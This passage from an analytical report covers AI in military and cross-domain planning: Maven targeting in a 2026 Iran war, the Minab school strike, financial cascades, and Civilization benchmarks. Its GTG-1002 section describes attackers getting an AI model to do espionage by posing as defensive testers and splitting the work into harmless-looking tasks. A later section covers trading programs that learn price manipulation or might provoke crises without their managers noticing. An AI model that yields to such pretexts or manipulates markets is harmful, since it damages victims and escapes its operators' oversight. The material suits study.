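On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war on Iran began, Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, set up seven "pace-setting" projects. Each has a single leader and reports progress monthly, and its intended users were to give a first demonstration within six months. Two of the projects are relevant to joint planning.

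Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. "Decision support" suggests that people will decide, but "execution" could include agents carrying out some steps themselves. The public memorandum sets no boundary between the two, and classified annexes cover other initiatives.

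Project Grant concerns deterrence, which means discouraging an action by threatening consequences. The department wants to move from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". A static posture would be Marenia keeping a fleet near the strait and hoping that this deters Tolvia. Dynamic pressure presumably means changing the pressure, measuring how Tolvia reacts and adjusting again. This sounds more like optimisation against an opponent than anything else in the strategy. However, the department has not published which kinds of pressure it would use, and it has no authority over most economic sanctions.

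Other parts of the strategy make a single planner less likely. The department prefers competition between small teams to centralised planning, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how much it affects their missions. The department also aims to get new commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and accepts that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Teams that compete on usage and speed are likely to produce many tools that each do one job well. They have little reason to check whether their tool's success makes another tool's work pointless, as happened with Marenia's blockade and its crane software.

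### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the closest thing to a shared planning system that Western forces are known to use. It began in 2017 as a project to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by the time of that war, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified possible targets, found the friendly unit best placed to strike each one, and proposed a course of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use.

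In late 2024, Anthropic's AI model Claude became part of the system. Commanders could then ask for lists of specific kinds of targets, such as missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the software could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to Klare, the US military has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

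The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven gave commanders one tool in place of "eight or nine systems". By September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) had reported that it replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

In the American version of Maven, officers decide whether to act on the system's recommendations. The step from recommendation to decision can be short. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, parts of Palantir's software can run automatically up to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

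NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), an announcement by SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters. The system connects command systems across the alliance, can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, and is now approved for real missions on NATO's classified network. Its best-documented work so far is in exercises, where it helped write the scenarios and automated the opposing side's responses. More than 10,000 people use it, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

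The Joint Warfare Centre (2026), NATO's training centre in Norway, expects Maven to improve "multi-domain exercises", but these domains are all military. NATO cannot use Maven to freeze a bank account, because its member states impose sanctions themselves. They also keep control of the intelligence they share. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, NATO can attach a tag that keeps the image out of the targeting tools.

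### The war on Iran

The United States used cyber, kinetic and economic measures against Iran in 2026, but it coordinated some of them much more closely than others. Cyber Command disrupted Iranian communications to prepare the way for the bombing that began on 28 February. The economic measures followed more slowly and were mostly reactions to events. The blockade, which used military force for an economic purpose, began about six weeks into the war. The oil waiver, its withdrawal after attacks on ships, and the plan for sanctions against Iran's trading partners did not come until the summer. Political leaders made these decisions, and no public account describes software that compared them with another week of bombing.

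Maven worked quickly on a narrower problem. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military mainly uses such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether striking more targets faster leads to victory, and he thinks leaders confused striking targets with winning.

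By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, was reportedly telling the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in that month's elections.

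Marenia's agencies had the same problem, since each could report success while the toll stayed in place. The comparison has limits, because perhaps no mixture of bombs, sanctions and concessions, however well planned, would have reopened the strait by November. Also, Cooper's argument for the tools was that they let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", which is a military aim, and they may well have achieved it.

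### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city about 16 miles from the strait. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total at no more than 168. The school shared a walled compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. It was once part of the base, but had been a school with its own fence for more than a decade.

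The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first stages of the military's own damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Trump told reporters in June that he did not think it was an American strike, and later said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have caused it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

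There is also broad agreement that the target records were wrong, since they still listed the site as a Guard facility. Reporters have found two failures behind this. First, an American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding did not spread far enough among the agencies and staffs that needed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes this to systems that could not exchange data. Second, Cohen's sources said that just before the war, databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's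 *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Accounts differ on the role of AI. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven put the site on its list of recommended targets and that some officers trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the same investigation as a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence and rushed timetables as well as reliance on AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a likelier cause than new technology, and Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not cite the inquiry.

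These accounts can be reconciled. If Maven recommended the site because of a wrong record, the original mistake was human, the software passed it on, and the officers who approved the strike failed to catch it. Nobody has established whether they would have caught it with more time. Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite images had little reason to doubt the label. The military had also cut the staff responsible for finding such mistakes. A former official of the Pentagon's civilian protection office told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike.

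Militaries made such errors long before AI. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results. Cohen reported that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official said the formal investigation had taken its place.

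The strike also had effects in the social domain. Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the number 168, the death toll given by state media. The team that negotiated with Washington over a pause in the war called itself "Minab 168", and pro-Iranian groups made viral videos showing the children as Lego figures. A system that ranks sites by military importance does not account for these effects. A joint planner could in principle have counted the political damage from killing children, but only if someone had included it in the objective and the planner's data had identified the building as a school.

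### GTG-1002

A hacking campaign in 2025 came closer to an AI system that acts on its own, though only in the cyber domain. Anthropic detected it that September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive security tests and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched the networks of about 30 organisations for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

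Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, such as to approve moving from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Some security researchers doubted how independent the agent had been, partly because Anthropic published no technical traces for others to examine.

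Even if Anthropic's estimate is somewhat high, Claude needed far fewer approvals per action than Maven, though it had a much smaller range of actions. The work suited an agent because every step took place on computers it could reach, and no bank, ministry or ship's captain had to cooperate. Marenia's cyber agency could similarly hand its work on the crane software to an agent. Its finance ministry could let an agent draft the order to freeze Tolvian accounts, but banks would obey the order only if someone with legal authority had signed it.

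### Was human coordination the bottleneck?

Supporters of these systems often argue that armed forces already have the weapons and data they need, but that human coordination is too slow to use them together. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads the AI work on NATO's Maven, told SIGNAL Media that armies had tanks and aircraft in the First World War but could not make them work together until they had good radios in the Second. He thinks machines now have to exchange data directly, with people getting involved only when they must but keeping enough control to change the course of a losing fight.

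The war on Iran supports part of this. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, according to the Bloomberg investigation. The note about the school was lost between offices, and a better-connected system might have delivered it. The Decoder says AI is supposed to close such gaps.

Faster communication would not have fixed the causes of other delays and failures. Commanders received the warnings about old intelligence and chose to go ahead. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command had begun using strict classification rules to keep even basic planning details, which used to be shared, from other parts of the military. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven project, complains in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* of a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Training may change their minds. The tags that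 keep some images out of targeting also slow things down, but countries share the images on condition that the tags are used, so removing them could leave the system with less data.

Speeding up one step can also move the bottleneck to the next. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that a target is not civilian. M.L.R. Smith argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that if machines make analysis and options plentiful, judgement becomes scarce in strategy, though he leaves open whether AI might one day supply that too. His view fits the situation in July, when the target list was exhausted and bombing had not reopened the strait. By then the Americans needed to decide what to do next rather than find targets faster.

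In the sanctions example, giving Marenia's agencies a common objective was worth twelve times as much as letting one tell the other what it knew. The ratio depends on the numbers in the example, but the distinction between sharing an objective and sharing information applies here. Maven passes on information very well, but a common objective for the bombing, the blockade and the sanctions would have had to come from the president and his cabinet. AI has therefore removed a bottleneck within the kinetic domain. The claim that it would do the same between domains remains untested.

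### The distance to a joint planner

The table compares the known systems by what they can choose and what their operators count as success. Much about the two American projects is secret.

| System | Domains | What the AI does | What counts as success | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (United States) | Mainly kinetic | Recommends targets, units and weapons | Targets found and struck quickly | Military officers |
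| Maven (NATO) | Military domains | Shares data, supports planning, runs opponents in exercises | A faster and more widely shared picture | NATO commanders, within members' limits on data |
| Agent Network | Military campaigns | Supports decisions, possibly carries out some steps | Speed, usage and effect on missions | Not public |
| Project Grant | Not public | Not public | "Interpretable results" from pressure | Not public |
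| GTG-1002 | Cyber | Carried out most steps of each intrusion | Useful data stolen | Human operators, at a few points |

On the public evidence, none of these systems compares actions from two or more of the four domains by their effect on a single objective. The social domain is the furthest from being included, since none of the systems with a published purpose plans persuasion. The economic domain appears mainly as bombing targets. The White House counted 1,450 industrial sites among the targets in Iran.

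Commercial language models can already draft a plan that combines sanctions, intrusions, a blockade and a publicity campaign, but a fluent draft is not evidence that the model has correctly estimated how actions in one domain affect the others. No government is known to have given one system the data of several ministries, an objective that takes priority over the ministries' own, and the authority to act on the result. Each step would require a political decision, which the ministries that stood to lose control would probably resist.

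Joint planning could also arise informally. GenAI.mil, another of the seven American projects, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. If a planner at Central Command and an official working on sanctions both asked the same model what to do about Iran, their proposals might start to fit together without anyone deciding that they should. As with the pricing programs, the extent of this would depend on what information each copy had and what its user had asked for.

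## How does a disturbance in one domain reach the others?

No known system chooses an action in one domain for its effects in another, but actions have such effects anyway. If Marenia slows the cranes at Tolvia's port, the damage spreads to whatever depends on the port, whether or not Marenia foresaw it. A failure that causes others in linked systems is called a cascade. Network scientists have worked out in theory how cascades grow. Cyberattacks, market crashes and, in 2026, drone strikes have caused real cascades.

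### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a power grid and a communications network. Each power station needs one computer to control it, and that computer needs the same station for electricity, so if either fails, both fail. Within each network, the nodes (stations or computers) are linked at random. A node works only while it belongs to its network's core, the one large cluster containing a substantial share of the network's nodes.

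The cascade starts when a random share of the power stations fails, and then runs as follows.

1. The computers paired with those stations fail with them.
2. Some surviving stations were linked to the core of the grid only through stations that failed. They are now cut off, so they stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The communications network has different links, so these losses cut off a different set of computers, which take their own stations down.
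4. The grid breaks up further, and the process repeats until a round causes no new failures or nothing is left.

A single random network averaging four links per node keeps a core as long as more than 25% of its nodes survive the first failure. For two coupled networks, Buldyrev and colleagues found that the threshold is 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node, or about 61% with four links. The table shows the share of nodes still working after each stage of the cascade, calculated from their equations for very large networks of this kind.

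| Nodes that survive the first failure | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 4 | Stage 7 | Stage 10 | Stage 13 | Stage 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 59% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 60% | 53% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 27% | 18% | 0% |

A difference of five percentage points at the start decides whether almost half the system survives or none of it. The fatal cascade is also hard to recognise halfway through. Its seventh and eighth stages each destroy only about 1.5% of the nodes, so an engineer might reasonably think the worst was over, but the cascade then speeds up again.

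The coupled pair also collapses abruptly as the initial damage increases. About 31% of its nodes still work at the threshold, and slightly more damage leaves none working, whereas the core of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing. A single network with a few large hubs, which are nodes with very many links, withstands random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. Coupling reverses this result, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

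### When links help

Other models suggest that some linkage between networks makes them safer. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models nodes that pass on load instead of simply failing. Load arrives one unit at a time at random nodes, and each node can hold a limited amount. A node that reaches its limit topples and sheds one unit to each neighbour, which may then topple as well.

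The researchers linked two such networks and varied the share of nodes with a connection to the other side. As this share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that at least half of a network would topple fell by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed the excess load. Beyond that share, the chance rose again, because cascades from the neighbour crossed over more easily and each new link let the whole system carry more load, which fed larger cascades.

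The best number of links also depends on whose losses count. As links were added, the largest cascades across both networks grew, even as each network on its own became safer. When the networks had unequal capacity, the larger one did best with about 30% of its nodes linked and the smaller one with about 5%. A grid owner who builds connections for protection can therefore make the worst blackout across both grids larger, much as Marenia's planner harmed a neighbour that its objective left out.

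Real power grids differ from both models. When a line fails, electricity reroutes according to the laws of physics, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. A communications network also helps the grid, for example by showing operators which lines are overloaded so that they can reduce supply or demand in time. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) includes both features in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and tests it by disabling 5% of the nodes at random.

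The effect of coupling depended on what happened when a link broke. More coupling made the grid more robust if the communications equipment had battery backup, and also if the equipment could fail when the local power supply did. Coupling was harmful only in the most extreme case, in which a power station shut down the moment it lost its communications link. Korkali and colleagues consider that case unrealistic because engineers design real systems to avoid it.

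Besides a map of the links between Tolvia's systems, Marenia's planner would need information on what each link does, what backup exists, and how long the backup lasts. Even Tolvia's port authority might not have all of that information.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya cyberattack hit Ukraine in June 2017 and spread around the world within hours. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes, and used it to send out software that made computers permanently unusable. Inside a company, the software stole passwords and exploited a flaw in Windows to move between machines, so a multinational with one infected computer in Ukraine could lose its network on every continent.

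The NotPetya cyberattack spread through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and hit the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odesa office. The attack disabled 17 of the company's 76 port terminals, and lorries queued outside because staff could no longer look up which container went where. Maersk's chairman later said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and lost only about a fifth of its volume in the meantime, because employees worked by hand. The company put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. It could rebuild its network partly because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, preserving the only intact copy of a crucial directory.

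The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva) traces the damage to the customers of the companies that NotPetya hit directly, and finds that these customers lost about four times as much profit as the companies themselves. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, and many used bank credit to get through the disruption. The network models leave out both alternative suppliers and credit, and a node in them fails when it loses its partner.

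NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that the worldwide damage was not the goal. Even so, the people who released it had good reason to expect it to spread widely, because it was designed to spread by itself.

### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces, among others. Western governments later attributed the attack to Russia. By Viasat's account, the hackers entered through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

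Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, used the same network to monitor and control 5,800 turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. It lost remote contact with all of them, and some did not get new modems for weeks. The turbines kept running in automatic mode, so the electricity supply continued.

This matches the result for the Polish grid. The satellite link was used to supervise the turbines, which could run without it for a time. If they had been built to stop whenever they lost contact, an attack on military communications might have removed several gigawatts of generation from Germany's grid in a single morning. Such a chain is hard to foresee, because the attackers would have had to know which satellite service a German turbine company rented and how its turbines behaved without it.

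### A false tweet and a crash without a cause

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. Within about three minutes, the large American companies in the S&P 500 index lost roughly $136 billion in market value. Some of the selling came from trading programs that scan the news. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

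The stolen password affected the stock market because people and programs acted on a false story. Most of the losses were unrealised, though anyone who sold at the bottom lost money. The market recovered quickly because reporters were in the White House at the time and could easily check the story, whereas a rumour about a bank's hidden losses could take weeks to disprove.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began without a false story and stayed within the economic domain, but it is the best-documented example of algorithms making one another's behaviour worse. According to the American market regulators, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its only rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another,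 which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the temporary loss in value at almost $1 trillion. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny.

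The exchange that ran the futures market disputed the regulators' account and said the fund's orders were too small a share of trading to have caused the crash. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. If his orders contributed, part of the disturbance was deliberate, but there is no sign that he intended a crash of that size.

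Wang and Saxena tested whether traders based on language models would make both kinds of event worse. They first recorded how three commercial models traded a single holding. All three sold everything after one fake headline, and after the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. One ignored the Associated Press tweet. The researchers then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate test without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

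These results depend on how the agents trade. Each one sells its whole holding in a single order, whereas a professional trader would usually split up a large sale. The agents' orders also arrive at almost the same time. The crashes disappeared when the researchers added firm loss limits outside the models, but the 15 academic trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena examined mostly lacked such controls. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026.

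### Data centres in the Gulf

In the war on Iran, military strikes directly disrupted computing. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing and storage to other companies. Six months later, Amazon gave up trying to restart several of them, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

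Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with their own power and network connections. A fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this protection is limited when an attack destroys several sites in the same region. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region is effectively offline and that Amazon cannot recover data that customers kept only in one of the three Emirati zones. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

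Backups that fail independently in peacetime can fail together in a war, because the attacker chooses what to hit. Models that start with random failures handle this poorly. It also means the damage depended heavily on customers' earlier decisions. Companies with a second copy in Europe had a difficult week or month, while those without one lost their records permanently.

The disturbance then reaches investment. Gulf governments had hoped to turn the region into a centre for AI, and Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the lasting damage as a test of those multibillion-dollar plans. It is too early to measure how much investment will go elsewhere, and hard to separate the effect of the drone damage to data centres from that of the war as a whole.

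The war's largest economic effects came through energy. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, links the conflict to higher energy prices, inflation and interest rates. It also describes the spread of trouble between financial markets as limited and Britain's financial system as resilient. Disturbances can therefore spread far and cost a great deal without causing the kind of collapse that occurs in the coupled networks.

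### Could a trading model learn to cause a crisis?

There is no public evidence that the people behind NotPetya, the Viasat attack or the drone strikes worked out the whole chain of effects in advance, and no AI system chose the targets for their effects in another domain. These cases are evidence that links between domains exist and can carry damage across borders within hours, but not that a planner could predict those links well enough to use them.

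In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more autonomous trading models might learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make those events more likely. For example, a model that had bet on falling prices would gain by starting a panic. Nobody would have to instruct it to do so, and its managers might not notice.

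The committee presented this as a scenario and cited no study to support it. It also found that autonomous trading models did not yet seem to be widely used. Trading firms that used neural networks mostly kept them within fixed rules and under human supervision. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, only 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, had raised a similar concern in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech on AI and financial stability. According to FIN, a news service for financial institutions, one of the two risks he described was that trading agents' incentives could diverge from the public good. In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

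The most relevant experiment since then is in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026). It tested whether a program that learns by trial and error would discover how to manipulate a price without being told that this was possible. The program traded one asset over 21 steps and had to start and finish with none of it, so it could expect a profit only from the effect of its own trades on the price.

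Manipulation was possible because large trades in this market move the price less per share than small ones. The price moves in proportion to the size of the trade raised to the power 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves it only about 1.26 times as far. A trader can make ten small purchases, each pushing the price up a step, and then sell everything in one order that pushes it down by little more than one step. Large orders also carry an extra cost, which limits this strategy.

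When the price fluctuated moderately, the program found profitable strategies of this type and did better than a conventional method that was given the correct form of the market's equations but had to estimate their parameters from data. The conventional method did better when the price fluctuated very little. Neither method could find the manipulation when the price fluctuated a lot, because random movements hid the effect of the trades.

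This supports one part of the Bank's warning, that a profit-seeking program can learn on its own to distort a market. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite an earlier example, a 2020 study by Mizuta in which an evolutionary algorithm learned to inflate a price and then sell to traders who followed the trend. The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high are another example. None of these programs learned to cause a crisis, though, and the 2026 program failed in the most volatile markets, which most resemble a market under stress.

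The Bank's own work since 2025 has concentrated on the simpler danger that many agents will do the same thing at once. By April 2026 it was simulating such herding, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents reacting in unison could cause a market meltdown (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Hall returned to the subject in November and added collusion and threats to liquidity (how easily traders can find a buyer or seller) (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Wang and Saxena's simulations support the concern about herding, but their agents sold because they believed bad news or followed falling prices, not because they were trying to cause a crash.

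A program that learns only by trial and error would have trouble discovering that it can profit from crises, because they are rare and it would need to go through several. A language model could work out the strategy without that experience, since its training data include many accounts of traders who made fortunes in crashes. The language-model sellers similarly reached high prices without long practice. Whether a model would use the strategy depends on how it handles actions that are profitable but harmful.

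## What do AI agents do when one goal spans several domains?

Strategy games are the easiest place to watch an AI agent pursue one goal across several domains. In the Civilization series, each player runs a country's economy, research, army, culture and diplomacy at the same time. A player can win in several ways, such as by conquering the other players or completing a space programme. All of these activities draw on the same cities and money, so a player who builds a library now may have too few troops when a neighbour attacks. The games are therefore a reasonable model of joint optimisation, although a reckless plan in them does no harm outside the game.

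### Keeping track of the whole game

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to Civilization VI through 76 tools, which the agents used to look up information and give orders. A game could last more than 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls. The agents saw only the information they requested. A human player can notice a rival's rising score in the corner of the screen, but an agent would miss it unless it requested the score.

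Models from four companies played 23 complete games against the built-in opponents and won three, all by the scientific route and in the easiest scenario. Every agent had a written guide that advised checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's approaching victory at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent did not check during that time. In the other 12 it checked and lost anyway, so checking more often might not have helped much.

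The agents also failed to carry out many of their own plans. They kept a diary of steps for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues gave full credit for each step completed within ten turns and half credit for each step partly completed. The overall score was 57.7%, and the averages for three model families ranged from 48.2% to 65.8%. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall score only to 63.4%. Some of the abandoned steps were probably sensible changes of plan, but they lowered the score just as neglected steps did.

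Poor follow-through is especially harmful to a joint plan. In the sanctions example, Marenia's joint plan, with both measures at 4, brings a benefit of 16, or nothing if only one measure goes ahead. The separate agencies' milder plan brings 12, or 4 if only one does. If each measure independently has a probability p of going ahead, the joint plan is better on average only when p is above ⅔. With p at 57.7%, the diary score, the joint plan averages 5.3 and the milder plan 5.9. A planner that allowed for its own unreliability would set both measures at about 2.8 and average 6.5. The comparison is rough because the diary score is not a probability of this kind, but it shows that an agent can lose the whole benefit of a better plan through ordinary forgetfulness.

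These 23 games were a pilot study. They are too few to rank the models, newer models have since overtaken all of those tested, and the study included no simple scripted player using the same tools for comparison.

### Dividing the work

In a different benchmark with the same name, *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model sets strategy each turn in Civilization V, while the game's own code moves the units and manages the cities. The model chooses what kind of victory to aim for, which technologies and policies to adopt, and the values of 34 weights, such as how readily to attack and how much to value gold. Marenia's joint planner would have roughly the same job, setting the strength of each measure and leaving the ministries to carry it out.

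In 307 games, none of the seven language models consistently beat the game's built-in strategist, which follows hand-written rules. Four combinations of model and set-up matched it, with ratings within nine points of its 1,500. A version of the built-in player with fixed strategic settings and randomly chosen technologies and policies was rated 1,339. On the usual rating scale, the built-in strategist would finish ahead of that version about 72% of the time. Good strategy across the domains therefore helps in this game, but the language models were no better at it than the hand-written rules. The same group had found a similar result in 2,327 games with two open models (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Vox Deorum*).

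The models also tended to stick with one strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% to 78% of its time pursuing a scientific victory. Most models changed their target two to six times per game, usually when they were already losing, while the built-in strategist changed almost 20 times. A government that relied on a single model for joint planning could acquire a similar bias without noticing, and it would affect all four domains at once.

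In one set-up, a weaker model first condensed the military, economic and diplomatic news into separate briefings. This raised the rating of the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 by 67 points but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 99, although Sonnet's ratings are less certain than the others. Summaries can reduce the amount a planner has to process, but they can also omit the connections between domains.

Another agent for Civilization-style games has a separate plan and controller for each of six domains. Its designers argue that a model planning all six in one answer gives each too little attention and favours urgent matters, neglecting city-building first. Their agent had a higher average score than five other language-model agents, but it also received a better description of the map and feedback during play, so the separate plans may explain only part of the improvement. One planner still wrote all six plans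 for the same goal, so this was joint optimisation with the labour divided. An effective AI planner for Marenia might similarly divide its work by domain, as a cabinet does among ministries.

### A game that rewards the first launch

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models fought 54 one-on-one matches on a small grid, each trying to destroy the enemy's base. Players could send messages, offer ceasefires and issue ultimatums, but their uranium stocks stayed secret. Nuclear rushes, in which a player races to build and launch a nuclear weapon, dominated, with a share of 85% overall and 78% under the later, more consistent version of the rules. Typically only one side launched. The models negotiated a lot but almost never reached an agreement.

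Ricci attributes this pattern largely to the game's rules, so it is weak evidence that language models are reckless with nuclear weapons. Players launched secretly and at the same time, which left little room for deterrence. A hidden stockpile cannot deter anyone, just as Marenia cannot threaten Tolvia with a secret flaw in its crane software. The players' only goal was to destroy the enemy's base, so they also gained nothing from restraint.

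Conquest with ordinary forces was rarer but faster, taking 12.3 turns on average against 18.9, so the rush was not simply the quickest way to win. The results also call for caution because the matches were few and unevenly distributed among the models, the models did not swap sides, and two phrases of tactical advice had slipped into the prompts. About 58% of the models' illegal moves came from mistakes about hidden parts of the board or the current state of the game. As in Civilization VI, the agents often acted on wrong beliefs about their own situation.

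### From a hacking test to pressure on a person

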